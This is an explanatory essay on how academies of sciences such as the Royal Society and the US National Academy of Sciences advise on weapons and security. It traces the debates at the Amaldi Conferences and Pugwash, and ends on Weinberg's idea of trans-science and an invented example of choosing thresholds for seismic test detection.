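# Should academies of sciences advise on security policy, speak to the public, or keep to technical problems?

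## What is an academy of sciences, and how does one give advice?

An academy of sciences is a self-governing body of scientists who elect their own members, often under a state charter and sometimes with partial state funding. Two of the best known are the Royal Society of London, which dates from 1660, and the US National Academy of Sciences, which Congress created in 1863. Academies honour research, publish journals and award grants, and in many countries they advise the government on questions that depend on science. Most governments also have their own expert committees, and some have a chief scientific adviser, a post that the United States introduced in 1957 and Britain in 1964.

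Questions about weapons depend on science, and academies have long disagreed about how to handle them. Some members want an academy to solve narrow technical problems, such as whether an instrument can detect a hidden nuclear test, and not to address the public. Others want it to advise governments and the United Nations on what to do. Some also worry that a scientific body that keeps quiet about urgent dangers feeds hostility to science. Participants debated these views in Rome in 1989 at one of the Amaldi Conferences, a series of meetings on global security held since 1988. Academies and scientific societies send experts to these meetings, but the experts speak for themselves. The disagreement is partly political, but much of it comes from what kind of body an academy is and who has to answer for what it says.

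### Members and money

Members of the US academy elect new members for their research, as LabX explains in *About the National Academy of Sciences*. Their opinions about missiles are not considered, so an academy may contain both people who designed nuclear weapons and people who marched against them. Any policy statement in the academy's name will commit some members to a position they think is wrong.

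This sets an academy apart from similar bodies. The staff of a government laboratory are employees, and a ministry sets their programme and can keep their findings secret. A professional society, such as one for engineers, admits almost anyone with the right training and looks after the interests of the occupation. People join a campaign group because they already agree on what should happen.

*Natural Knowledge, Inc* (Moxham, 2019) describes the present Royal Society as both a private club and a publicly funded national body that advises on policy, publishes journals and funds research. It does not regulate or teach, although its Fellows (members) considered doing both in its early years. By contrast, the Académie des Sciences in Paris, founded in 1666, began as a small group of researchers paid by the government, and the Soviet academy ran whole research institutes. Academies of this type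 have more in-house expertise, but also more to lose by displeasing the state.

Hunter (2010), in *Early Science*, recounts that the Royal Society's founders hoped for a lavish endowment but never got it, and had to live on subscriptions of 52 shillings a year from Fellows they elected by secret ballot. The Society could afford only a handful of paid staff. One advantage of this poverty was that no patron could threaten to stop paying.

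In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences now works with sister academies of engineering and medicine, and the three call themselves the National Academies. In *Purpose*, the National Academies describe themselves as a private, nonprofit institution for which thousands of experts volunteer each year. Sponsors, including government departments, pay for individual projects. Because the people who want an answer often pay for the work, the institution needs procedures to protect its independence. Those procedures did not keep the National Academies from coming under attack in 2026.

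### Two rules about speaking as a body

The two academies began with nearly opposite rules about what they would say as institutions.

During the Civil War, the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to Incorporate the National Academy of Sciences*, which Abraham Lincoln signed on 3 March 1863. The act required the Academy to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever a government department called on it. The government would cover the actual expenses but pay nothing for the Academy's services. In its *Governing Documents*, the Academy still describes answering such requests as an obligation.

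The act also names the first fifty members, and the list suggests that security was part of the academy's work from the start. Twelve are listed with an affiliation to the Army, the Navy, one of the two service academies or the Naval Observatory, though one of them, the naval officer J.A. Dahlgren, declined. From then on the members chose their own successors, and an amendment of 1870 removed the limit of fifty.

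In the act, Congress did not forbid the Academy to offer advice that nobody has requested. It also did not specify whether the public may read the reports, or what the Academy should do when a department's question is partly scientific and partly political. The act is therefore compatible with both a more outspoken academy and a quieter one.

The Royal Society's rule grew out of a problem with its journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. The Society's Secretaries had run the journal for most of a century, according to the Society's *Advertisement*, a notice at the front of the 1805 volume. In March 1752 a committee took over the choice of papers, which made it easier for readers to mistake publication for approval. The committee denied giving any such approval, saying that it chose papers because the subject was important or the treatment good, and that the facts rested only on the author's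 credit. It also stated an established rule of the Society "never to give their opinion, as a Body, upon any subject", whether of "Nature or Art". The Society was still printing the rule in the 1855 volume.

The committee was objecting to inventors who showed a device at a meeting, received thanks from the chair, and then told the newspapers that the Society had applauded it. The committee explained that the thanks were only a civility. The passage does not discuss ministers, wars or elections.

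The two texts cover almost the same subjects, "science or art" in one and "Nature or Art" in the other, where "art" means practical technique. Congress demanded a collective answer on any of them, while the Royal Society refused to give one. Taken literally, the British rule is much stricter than a ban on politics, because it also excludes a collective verdict on whether a machine works. Members who want academies to keep to technical problems would like them to deliver that sort of verdict.

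The Society's reputation for staying out of politics rests on a different document, a memorandum declaring that the Fellows will pursue natural knowledge without "meddling with Divinity, Metaphysics, Moralls", politics, grammar, rhetoric or logic. Historians long credited it to Robert Hooke, the Society's first curator of experiments, but its author was most probably Sir Robert Moray, a courtier and one of the most influential founders, as Harrison notes in *Religion and the Early Royal Society*. Moray's authorship gives the memorandum some weight, but it is not part of the royal charter.

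Harrison also points out that "meddle" could then mean to contend or fight. On this reading, the founders were happy to discuss God's design in nature, as many of them did at length, and wanted only to keep out the doctrinal disputes that had divided England. Harrison's argument is about theology, but it probably applies to politics too, since the Fellows had just lived through a civil war and a quarrel about either subject could have broken up a club that depended on their subscriptions. The National Museum of Australia, in *Royal Society London*, describes weekly meetings that covered a wide range of scientific topics and excluded only religion and politics.

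The Society avoided arguments in its meetings, but it still advised the state. Moxham recounts that in 1662 it resolved to print its answers to the Commissioners of the Navy, who had asked about materials for shipbuilding. This work led to John Evelyn's book on timber, *Sylva*. Around the same time, Moray reported that the king wanted the Society to examine every new mechanical invention before it received a patent. Within two years of its foundation, the Society was answering technical questions from a military department, much as the American charter would later require.

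Its leaders were political men too. Govier (2024), in *The political alignment of presidents of the early Royal Society of London*, traced the careers of the eleven presidents between 1662 and 1703. All of them held senior government office, and ten sat in Parliament, eight as Royalists or Tories and two as Whigs. The president's party tended to change with the party in power, and Govier concludes that the Society was not apolitical. That may be a little strong, because a learned society that needs protection will pick a president with friends at court. The choice reveals little about what the other Fellows believed or whether the Society ever took sides on public questions. But the finding does narrow the meaning of the Society's distance from politics, which limited what the Fellows would argue about or endorse together but not whom they served individually.

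The rule against corporate opinions has since lapsed, and the Royal Society now routinely gives advice on policy. Academies remained reluctant to speak on weapons for longer, and some in Europe still refused between 1986 and 1988.

### Arms control and verification

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, with ways to check that the parties keep to them. A treaty may cap the number of missiles on each side, or ban a type of weapon or test altogether. Two states can keep large arsenals under an arms control treaty and still be safer because of it.

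Verification is checking, by technical means or by inspection, whether countries are complying with an arms control agreement. Satellites photograph missile silos, inspectors visit bases, and seismometers record the shaking from underground explosions. Since no method catches everything, governments need to know how large a violation could escape notice, and this is where they most obviously need scientists.

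### A consensus study, from request to release

An academy's most formal way to advise is the consensus study. An appointed committee of experts agrees on the findings, and outside experts review the report before release. At the US National Academies, for example, a study might begin when a government department is considering a treaty against nuclear tests and wants to know whether another state could cheat.

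A study starts when a government department asks for it and agrees to pay. Congress can also request one, and the academies sometimes propose a subject themselves and look for someone to fund it.

The staff and the sponsor then agree on a written task. In *Process*, the National Academies call this developing the scope of a project, and it probably shapes the result more than any later step. A committee of geophysicists can answer "How small an explosion could the present network of seismometers detect?", but "Should the country sign the treaty?" would need different people and might never produce agreement.

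Next the academies choose the committee. Its members are volunteers and need not belong to an academy. For the question about seismometers, the staff would look for specialists in earthquakes and weapon design, and perhaps a former inspector. They also try to balance opinions, because a panel of only the treaty's supporters would be unlikely to convince anyone else.

Before the work begins, the academies check for conflicts of interest, meaning that someone stands to gain from the advice. For example, an engineer has a conflict if their company sells seismometers to the government. A point of view, such as that of a physicist who has argued against test bans for twenty years, is a different problem, which the academies usually address by also appointing someone with the opposite view.

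The committee then gathers evidence. Members read the research, question officials and outside experts, and commission analysis where they find a gap. When the subject is weapons, some of the best evidence may be secret, so members need security clearances and part of the report may have to stay classified. Readers of the public version must then take some of the reasoning on trust.

The members draft the text in private, without the sponsor's involvement. They argue over it until they can all sign it or a dissenter decides to write separately. A finding that survives this process has persuaded people who began far apart, which is the main reason to believe it. The need to agree also tends to weaken bold claims. Where the members cannot agree, they may say less, and readers can easily mistake the omission for a lack of evidence.

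The National Academies next send the draft to independent experts chosen for their range of views. These reviewers comment on whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the committee has answered the question it was given, and the committee has to respond. The academies release the report to the sponsor and the public only after this review. The National Academies themselves call their combination of expertise and procedure the "gold standard" for guidance. The procedure does provide safeguards that are missing when an individual expert gives advice over the telephone.

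The finished report carries the names of the committee members and the academies. The academies' elected members do not vote on it, and most will not have read it, so the report does not imply that they agree with it. An academy whose members disagree can still publish findings because it vouches for the procedure and leaves the conclusions to the committee.

### Three other ways to act

A consensus study often takes a year or more and needs a question that evidence can settle. Academies and their members can also give advice in other ways, which differ in who hears it and whose reputation is at stake.

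| Way of acting | Who hears it | Whose name it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus study | The sponsor and the public | The academy and the committee |
| Private dialogue | Foreign experts, and officials on each side | The participants, with the academy as host |
| Joint statement | Governments, and the public through the press | Every academy that signs |
| Members speaking for themselves | Anyone who will listen | The individual |

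Private dialogue means unofficial talks between experts from different countries, who report to their governments but not to the public. Diplomats call it Track II, as distinct from official negotiation. The Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1980, has held such talks with foreign scientists. Participants can try out ideas that officials could not risk mentioning, because nobody has to defend them at home. The privacy also makes it very difficult for outsiders to tell whether the talks achieved anything.

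A joint statement is a short public text that several academies sign and address to governments. Boright, in *How Academies use science to enhance global security and well-being*, counts 112 academies that produce brief common statements on major global issues. The statements probably have to be brief, since another academy might refuse to sign over any added sentence. Boright's examples of joint work include sustainable energy, African agriculture and water. None concerns weapons, although the talk's title mentions "global security". This may be because an abstract has room for only a few examples.

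Finally, members can speak for themselves, in a newspaper, before a parliamentary committee or at a meeting. The best-known meetings of this sort are the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. They are independent of the academies, and participants represent neither their governments nor their employers. Academies do choose whom to send to the Amaldi Conferences, but these experts also speak only for themselves.

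Even the strictest version of the Royal Society's rule left individual Fellows free to publish what they believed. It could not stop them from using the Society's reputation when they did so, which is what the committee was objecting to when it complained about boastful inventors. A physicist who writes to a newspaper about missile defence and signs as a member of the national academy puts the academy in a similar position, because many readers will remember the title even though the opinion is one person's.

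## What did the academies disagree about at the Amaldi Conferences?

Experts at the Amaldi Conferences speak only for themselves because most western European academies would not take part in any other way. The US National Academy of Sciences had wanted a permanent committee of European scientists that could discuss weapons with its own committee, CISAC, and with the Soviet academy. It began looking for one in 1986 but never got it, and the conferences grew out of the attempt.

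Most of the record comes from one participant, Klaus Gottstein, an experimental physicist in Munich who had moved into science policy. *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future* (Gottstein, 2011) draws on his own letters and diaries, and he missed only one of the first eighteen meetings. He also campaigned for the conferences, and he wrote several of the letters to a superior he was trying to win over. The names and dates are probably reliable, but he chose which remarks to preserve.

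### The invitation from Washington

In February 1986 David Hamburg, who chaired CISAC's subcommittee on Europe, wrote to about a dozen European scientists. CISAC had been holding private talks with Soviet scientists since 1981, and it wanted to know who in Europe worked on the same problems. Hamburg proposed a single exploratory meeting and thought it too early "to relate formally to European institutions". Eleven people accepted: four from Britain, three from West Germany, two from Italy and one each from France and Sweden. At the end of June they met ten members of CISAC in Washington for three days and discussed the balance of forces in Europe, deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a missile shield based partly in space.

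The Europeans were being invited to copy CISAC, which combined technical work, private advice and public education, with different rules for each. Its terms of reference included studies, answers to requests from the government and Congress, and recommendations for "both public and private audiences". In 1984 it ran a two-day course on arms control for more than 200 members of the academy, then turned the material into a book that went to Congress and the press. In 1985 the Deputy Secretary of State asked it for a series of seminars for himself and other senior officials. Only the talks with the Soviet scientists were strictly confidential.

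In September Frank Press, the president of the US academy, wrote to Heinz Staab, the president of the Max Planck Society. The society runs research institutes and is not an academy, but West Germany had only regional academies, so it was a natural place to ask. Press wanted advice on organising a group of West European scientists who could meet CISAC regularly. He admitted that western Europe had no obvious counterpart to the US academy. There were already many valuable meetings on security in Europe, he wrote, but none served scientists who had built their reputations outside military work and now had to give informed opinions on it.

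Gottstein, who had been in Washington, sent Staab his own advice in October. He thought the presidents of the scientific organisations should decide whether to create a European committee, since the Americans had picked the eleven visitors ad hoc. This was sensible, but it left the decision to the people with the most to lose if an academy got into political trouble.

### How the Europeans answered

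Staab replied that his society, unlike the American academy, had no mandate to advise the government. The Royal Society and the French Académie des Sciences were apparently just as evasive, saying they had no mandate to deal with political problems.

The plea is partly convincing, because Congress obliged the American academy to report whenever a department asks, and Staab could not point to a similar duty. But a body can talk to foreign colleagues without having a duty to advise, and the history of the Max Planck Society suggests that the lack of a mandate was also convenient.

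In *Wissenschaft und Diplomatie*, Sachse (2023) used the society's archives to show that Staab had made a similar argument a year before Press wrote to him. In June 1985 Peter Glotz, a Social Democratic politician who sat in the society's senate, asked about its position on SDI. He and Helmut Schmidt, the former chancellor, also hoped for a scientific assessment of the American plans. Staab told them the society was not a competent adviser on the subject. He personally doubted that SDI could work, but said he would not express his doubts as president.

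In January 1986 one of the society's sections considered a proposal from Eckehart Speth, a physicist at its institute for plasma physics. Speth wanted a committee that would acquire the necessary expertise and perhaps send an opinion to the government. Staab told the section that this was a job for a national academy of sciences, which West Germany did not have. The section rejected the proposal by six votes to none, with six abstentions.

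Opponents had some reasonable objections. They doubted that the section had a wide enough range of experts, or that a committee could get all the information it needed. But Sachse points out that the society already employed people who knew the subject. Gottstein ran a research unit there that worked on SDI, and Hans-Peter Dürr, a theoretical physicist, was attacking the programme in newspapers and lectures. Staab thought the society should counteract public statements like Dürr's, and he had spoken to Dürr about them. Speth had argued that SDI might drain funds from other research, and the director of Speth's institute thought it dangerous for the society to judge government projects in its own interest.

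Staab became more receptive in March 1987, when Wolfgang Panofsky, the Stanford physicist who chaired CISAC, visited him in Munich. Staab offered to discuss a joint committee with West Germany's main research funder, the DFG, and with the regional academies, but by the autumn he felt another visit would be premature.

The Royal Society went a little further, and by the summer of 1987 it had asked three Fellows to study the American proposal: the defence science adviser Sir Ronald Mason, the engineer Sir William Hawthorne, whose research had led to the first British jet engine, and the nuclear physicist Sir Rudolf Peierls. They considered forming a group of about twenty Fellows that would work in a "low key" way on strictly scientific questions, such as how to verify a ban on chemical or biological weapons. Peierls later explained that the Society's members were all natural scientists, and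 that the social and political sciences belonged to a separate body, the British Academy.

This seems a better objection than the lack of a mandate. A chemist has no special authority on whether NATO should station fewer tanks in Germany. CISAC had dealt with this by recruiting widely, and about half its members did not belong to the National Academy of Sciences.

Other academies described their roles when scientists met in Rome in June 1988. Paul Germain said that the French academy tried to be the conscience of the scientific community and reported on controversial questions, for example in space research. It had only recently been asked to set up an exploratory committee on military matters. Ingemar Ståhl said that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences advised its government only on limited scientific questions, because Sweden had separate institutes for defence research, foreign relations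 and peace research. O. Nathan reported that members of the Danish academy gave advice only as individuals. By contrast, the Pontifical Academy had already sent the governments of the nuclear powers a document on the consequences of nuclear war.

The Swedish answer is reasonable, not timid, where a country has other competent institutes to advise on weapons, because the academy can then stay out of the subject without leaving the government uninformed. The same policy does more harm where nobody else independent of the ministries can give that advice.

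Only the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei in Rome set up a counterpart to CISAC at once. Its vice president, Edoardo Amaldi, took the initiative, and the group became known as SICA. SICA's first project was to compare ways of destroying nuclear warheads that the superpowers no longer needed. So the academy most willing to work on weapons under its own name chose a narrow technical problem.

It still drew criticism. Mason said that Italy lacked experience with nuclear weapons and that experts elsewhere were already working on such problems. In March 1988 Staab told the Royal Society's president that he preferred the Society's careful approach to that of the Italians, who were acting openly before they had any serious results.

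### Amaldi invites individuals

Amaldi found a format that the reluctant presidents could accept. In February 1987 he and Gottstein attended a huge forum on nuclear disarmament in Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev spoke. At breakfast, Amaldi suggested to a few colleagues that they prepare for using reactors to burn the material from surplus warheads. A year later he sent Gottstein a copy of an invitation to a workshop in Rome and called it "the first outcome of our conversation in Moscow".

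At CISAC's request, Amaldi at first invited only western academies. The presidents of the Royal Society and the Max Planck Society agreed that their institutions would not respond, but they did not object if individual members went. Staab added that he would not ask anybody to go. Amaldi therefore stressed that participants came as individuals and could not commit their academies. He also adopted the rules of the Pugwash Conferences, which excluded the press and barred participants from attributing remarks to one another afterwards. Forty-six scientists, nineteen of them from Italy, met in Rome on 23–25 June 1988.

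In July 1988 Amaldi wrote to the academies again, this time about a larger conference with eastern Europeans. He expected participants to report the substance of the discussions to their academies or to higher authorities, but the conference was not meant to negotiate a consensus or influence the political process. There would be no publicity beyond the existence of the meeting, its agenda and the names of those present.

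Even on these terms, the academies declined to join the Americans and Italians officially, which would have meant setting up their own committees. They again let individuals attend instead. About sixty scientists met in Rome on 6–9 June 1989, roughly half of them Italian. The US, French and Soviet academies each had five or six participants, and the Royal Society had only Peierls.

### What participants said in Rome in 1989

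On the last day they discussed whether to continue the meetings and what the main tasks should be. A month later Gottstein reported some of the remarks in a letter to Staab, and he quoted three of them in his history. Because of the rule on attribution, he did not name the speakers.

One remark was that academies exist to solve problems and should not try to sway the public or pressure politicians. Governments' trust lets the academies do factual work, so they should concentrate on narrowly defined questions and attract younger scientists with special abilities.

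A second remark was that the Royal Society had decided at its foundation in the seventeenth century not to become entangled in politics. Society now had problems that needed scientific advice, however, and the academies should prepare to give it to the United Nations. This account oversimplifies the history, since the early Society had advised the Navy. That work supports the case for giving advice, because it means that the founders did not regard all service to the state as an entanglement.

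The last was a warning that academies would strengthen the anti-scientific movement among the public unless they attended to the urgent problems of the day.

These three positions overlap a good deal. The case for solving limited problems is a case against public pressure. It leaves room for private advice and may even require it, since a government's trust is of little use to an academy that never tells the government anything. The further advice proposed was for the United Nations rather than the public. Nobody who asked academies to attend to urgent problems said that they had to do so in the press. All of the speakers could have approved of a committee that worked out how inspectors could find hidden stocks of chemical weapons and sent the results confidentially to the United Nations.

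They would probably have disagreed about which questions to take up. "Precisely limited questions" suggests problems like detecting a chemical or disposing of plutonium, whereas "societal problems" could include almost anything. They might also have disagreed about loyalty, since a government that trusts its academy may not like its advising an international body where rival states have a vote. Five of the participants in Rome came from the Soviet academy, which depended on its state far more than the Royal Society did, so they may have understood a government's trust as something closer to its permission.

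The warning about hostility to science also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that if silence is the problem, confidential work on urgent questions will not solve it, because the public cannot give academies credit for work it never hears about. Gottstein's letter to Staab has the same difficulty. He hoped that the conferences might counter "a dangerous increase of anti-scientific sentiments", but a few lines later he wanted academies to refrain from influencing the public directly, and he did not explain how both would happen.

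Participants in the 1990 discussion were more relaxed about academies speaking to the public. They said that academies could and should popularise science, and could help when supposed experts disagreed. One participant added that academies, "even in China", may sometimes criticise their government. A representative of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was attending for the first time.

### Gottstein's argument about Pugwash

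Gottstein had to explain to Staab why academies needed their own meetings when the Pugwash Conferences already brought together scientists from East and West. He answered that Pugwash suffered from having two aims that were often incompatible. It wanted to advise governments, but also to give the public correct information and, in particular cases, to lead protests against government actions it considered too risky. Academies would avoid this conflict, he said, if they concentrated on scientific problems and did not address the public.

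He knew the organisation he was criticising from the inside, having become chairman of the German Pugwash group in 1976 (obituary in Physik Journal, 2020).

The argument depends on how officials behave. A diplomat will speak frankly at a private meeting only if the other people there are unlikely to use what he says against his ministry. Sachse gives the example of a Pugwash workshop in Geneva in June 1983, which ended with a public appeal to postpone the stationing of new missiles in Europe. Pugwash had invited Klaus-Jürgen Citron, a senior disarmament official at the West German foreign ministry, who was angry because he did not want to be associated with the appeal. Only Pugwash's executive committee had issued it, but the press overlooked this, and Pugwash's secretary general told Citron that the press had made this mistake before.

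But although the appeal had embarrassed one official in Bonn, Pugwash remained a channel to governments. In March 1984, less than a year after the quarrel with Citron, it began a series of workshops on conventional forces in Europe that ran for almost seven years. Sachse reports that Soviet scientists and military officers attended regularly from 1985 and told Gorbachev about the ideas, which interested him.

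There is also some doubt about how far Pugwash roused the public. It was "hardly a household word" when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, according to a review of scholarship on Pugwash published by ISSF, a forum on international security. In the United States, it rarely attracted attention, and when it did, usually from people who accused it of serving the communists. If so, its public side brought it suspicion there without much of a following.

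In practice, the contrast between Pugwash and the academies was never very sharp. The Amaldi Conferences followed Pugwash's rules and drew on some of the same people. In September 1991, several organisers worked on the agenda for the next Amaldi meeting while at a Pugwash conference in Beijing.

Gottstein himself later wrote about the public in a different tone. In his history, which he presented in shorter form in Rome in November 2010, he argued that useful advice must consider the obstacles politicians face and how to overcome them. He thought the most effective way was often to show voters what might happen if the politicians ignored the advice.

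This is hard to reconcile with what Gottstein told Staab in 1989, when he counted supplying the public with correct information as part of the aim that conflicted with advising governments, even though showing people the consequences of a decision is arguably different from leading a protest against it. In 1994 he had proposed that academies set out the options for political action, including doing nothing, with the likely consequences of each and no recommendation. Voters could read such an analysis without being told what to think. But in the later passage, the point of informing voters is to get politicians past an obstacle, which is political pressure even if all the information is true.

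He probably never gave up either aim. In the Physik Journal obituary, two colleagues recall that he wanted scientists both to offer governments options and to inform the public about dangers. In 1989 he may have thought that different organisations should do these two jobs. He was also writing to a president who had praised caution, which may have affected how firmly he separated them. Still, his later remark shows a weakness in the argument for quiet advice. Academies that don't address the public may keep their access to ministers, but they give up what Gottstein came to regard as often the best way to get ministers to act.

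### The Guidelines of 1992–93

The conferences had no written constitution until July 1992, when participants at the fifth meeting, in Heidelberg, agreed on a set of Guidelines. Giorgio Salvini, Amaldi's successor as president of the Lincei, edited the Guidelines and distributed them in Rome the following year.

The first of ten points restricts the conferences to activities for which academies have special qualifications. The subject is international security and arms control, interpreted broadly enough to include chemical and biological weapons, the disposal of weapons and the social problems connected with them. Participants should also consider how the acquisition, transfer, deployment and use of weapons affect each other. Purely ecological, economic or political issues are excluded.

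The word "purely" leaves a lot of room. A further point also allows each meeting to give limited space, called a "window", to relevant problems of the excluded kinds, because events are unpredictable. The window was a compromise between weapons specialists and those who wanted a wider agenda, and they went on arguing for years about how wide it should be.

Under the other main points, discussions should be in a "conflict solving" spirit, and nobody should attend to present or defend a government's position. Governments and international organisations may refer questions to the conference. The secretariat is at the Lincei in Rome.

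On consensus, the participants in Heidelberg departed from what Amaldi had promised four years earlier.

| Point | Amaldi's letter of July 1988 | Guidelines of 1992–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Not a purpose of the conference | Each meeting should aim at it |
| Joint declarations | None | None |
| Record of the discussion | No pressure for joint minutes or proceedings | The host academy arranges a summary |
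| Reports to governments | Participants report the substance to their academies or higher authorities | Participants pass on the results and any consensus to their governments |

Gottstein does not explain the change. Amaldi had taken the format from the talks between CISAC and the Soviet academy, where a joint conclusion could have looked like an unofficial treaty. That danger was much smaller after the Soviet Union broke up. Governments also find it easier to use a conclusion experts agree on than a set of individual opinions.

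The ban on declarations protected the presidents. A consensus was the participants' own, so each of them could report it to a ministry at home without committing an academy or informing the press. The arrangement is clever, but outsiders cannot easily check it, because they cannot tell whether the participants described the same consensus in Moscow as in Washington. The scientific papers were more accessible, since the organisers' procedure was to print them all in full in the proceedings.

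The Guidelines gave everyone who had spoken in 1989 something they wanted. The restriction to arms control and the avoidance of declarations suited those who wanted limited problems, and the provision for questions from international organisations suited those who wanted to advise the United Nations. The window allowed other urgent problems into the programme. But none of the ten points deals with how the public would learn of any of this.

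### Why no European CISAC arose

In 1988 the organisers still saw the conferences as a step towards a European committee that could meet CISAC and the Soviet scientists on equal terms. Gottstein blames the failure to create one mainly on academies that were reluctant to get involved in matters outside academia and feared that working on arms control would be "meddling in politics".

The fear weakened quickly. The Royal Society had refused to respond as an institution in 1988, but in 1991 it hosted the fourth conference in Cambridge, and its president signed the invitations. In 1993 Germain described a new French committee on science, technology and strategy. If reluctance had been the only obstacle, Europe might well have had its committee by the mid-1990s.

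Another obstacle was that many bodies had to act. A European committee needed academies that would follow the subject between meetings, pay for the work and nominate experts. In Germany, a single conference required three organisations. The regional academies were the official hosts, the Max Planck Society organised it and the DFG paid for it. They took so long to agree on this arrangement that they could not invite anyone for 1991, which is partly why the Royal Society's offer was so welcome.

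Amaldi's solution may also have made the larger goal harder to reach. Because he invited individuals, an academy's president could support the conferences by sending a physicist to Rome for three days, without creating anything or taking on further obligations. Amaldi died in December 1989, and within two years the Cold War, which had made a European voice in the superpowers' talks seem urgent, was over.

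The academies did build permanent organisations for other purposes in the 1990s, including a global network, the InterAcademy Panel, in 1993 and a European association, ALLEA, in 1994. By 2010 the Panel had taken up subjects from cloning to ocean acidification, but had left arms control to the Amaldi Conferences. In 1998 John Boright asked whether the Amaldi group could give the Panel a written contribution on security. More than a decade later, Gottstein still considered the question open.

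In 2010 he proposed another attempt, in which each major academy would create a permanent committee like CISAC or SICA. The committees would send delegates to the conferences' advisory group, which would become the European CISAC. He hoped that Brussels might help to pay. His former employer, the Max Planck Society, was slow to take an interest in this sort of work. In an interview published by the society, Sachse recalled that when she spoke to its administrators in 2018, the general message was that they kept out of science diplomacy altogether.

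### The conferences since 2010

The conferences have continued but become less frequent, with thirteen in the first thirteen years, five more by 2010 and another five by 2024. The latest three were all in Rome, and the Lincei was the only European academy among their organisers. In that sense, the conferences still depend on the two academies that were willing to act under their own names in the 1980s.

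The organisers no longer try to avoid attention. *International Cooperation for Enhancing Nuclear Safety, Security, Safeguards and Non-proliferation* (Maiani, Jeanloz and colleagues, 2020) describes the October 2019 meeting, where SICA and CISAC brought together scientists, diplomats and officials, including experts from Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The Italian broadcaster RAI carried the opening sessions to raise public awareness, and the organisers closed the other sessions so that people could talk freely. They saw side discussions as a key product of the meeting because these brought together parties who might not otherwise meet. Separating the sessions is an easier way to address the conflict that Gottstein saw in Pugwash than separating the organisations, although a television audience may still associate a participant with whatever the keynote speaker demands.

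In 2019 Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called for nuclear weapons to be abolished. Fabiola Gianotti, the head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, wanted scientists to bring evidence to public debates and defend scientific progress against sceptical trends, much as someone in Rome had urged thirty years earlier.

The Lincei and the US academy met again in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Nuclear Risks and Arms Control* (Cotta-Ramusino, Lowenthal and colleagues, 2023) collects the papers. Pugwash joined the two academies in organising the next conference, in October 2024. Its proceedings, *Nuclear Weapon Risks in a Problematic Time*, edited by Cotta-Ramusino and Lowenthal, cover the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, the effects of nuclear war on the climate, military uses of artificial intelligence, and public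 opinion about rearmament. Cotta-Ramusino became secretary general of Pugwash in 2002, and Lowenthal directs CISAC.

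## Can advice on weapons and security be kept to facts?

The participants in Rome who wanted academies to keep to limited questions assumed that someone can separate the factual part of a weapons problem from the political part. Scientists would work out whether an inspection could detect cheating, and politicians would decide whether to sign the treaty. Philosophers and science advisers have argued since the 1950s about whether this division is possible. Most of their examples involve nuclear reactors, toxic chemicals or the climate, but the arguments apply fairly well to weapons.

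### Weinberg's mice

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but not answered by science. His main example was the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly dose regulators accepted for members of the public, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Weinberg calculated that testing this directly would take about eight billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

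Very rare accidents raise a similar problem. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophe at a reactor by combining the failure rates of its parts, and got about one in ten million per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. A direct check would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even that should produce only about one accident.

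Researchers could in principle answer these questions with more money and time. But Weinberg thought science could not predict what one person will do, because people vary too much and are conscious of what they are doing. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to guess how Khrushchev would behave and could not have found out by experiment. Weinberg also applied the term to questions of value, such as which branch of physics deserves more money.

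In a letter to *Minerva*, the journal that had published the article, a reader found the idea useful but complained that it mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The letter was also headed *Science and Trans-Science*. The distinction matters for arms control. If a network cannot distinguish small explosions from earthquakes, more seismometers may solve the problem, and an academy can usefully estimate how many it would take. But extra seismometers will not reveal whether a government intends to cheat.

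Weinberg wanted scientists to take part in debates that go beyond science. He thought their most important job there was to say where science ends, and he admitted that they often refuse to do so. In a bitter American dispute over low doses of radiation, for example, neither side would concede that the question could not be resolved. He wanted scientists with opposing politics to confront each other in public, as long as they kept to scientific standards, and he cited the quarrel over anti-ballistic missiles as a warning of what happens when they do not. He recommended handling matters beyond science through the ordinary political process or through formal hearings where each side can cross-examine the other.

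Weinberg also thought that public argument could improve technical decisions. Until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised-water reactors had no containment shells, because the engineers considered a serious accident impossible. American reactors had many layers of safety equipment. Weinberg partly credited the public for this, although he conceded that an influential advisory committee might explain the difference. This is only one comparison, but it counts against the view that academies should keep the public out of technical problems.

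Those who prefer limited questions can still take a workable rule from Weinberg, which is to answer what science can answer and say clearly where science stops. But the rule assumes that values stay out of the scientific answers, and other philosophers dispute that assumption.

### Fifty false alarms or four missed tests

An invented example illustrates the dispute. A network of seismometers monitors a country that has signed a ban on nuclear tests. Each year the country has about 1,000 earthquakes of a size that analysts could mistake for a small underground explosion. A computer scores every event by how closely it resembles an explosion, and the network raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Suppose the country secretly carries out ten tests a year. The network's designers are considering two thresholds.

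| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes that raise an alarm | 5% | 0.5% |
| False alarms a year | 50 | 5 |
| Tests detected | 9 | 6 |
| Tests missed | 1 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are real tests | 9 of 59 (15%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |

Neither threshold is more scientific than the other. The sensitive one misses only one test, but earthquakes cause most of its alarms, and each alarm may lead to a demand for an inspection or a public accusation. After a few years, other governments may stop taking the alarms seriously. People are more likely to believe alarms under the strict threshold, but it misses four tests, which might be enough to develop a new warhead.

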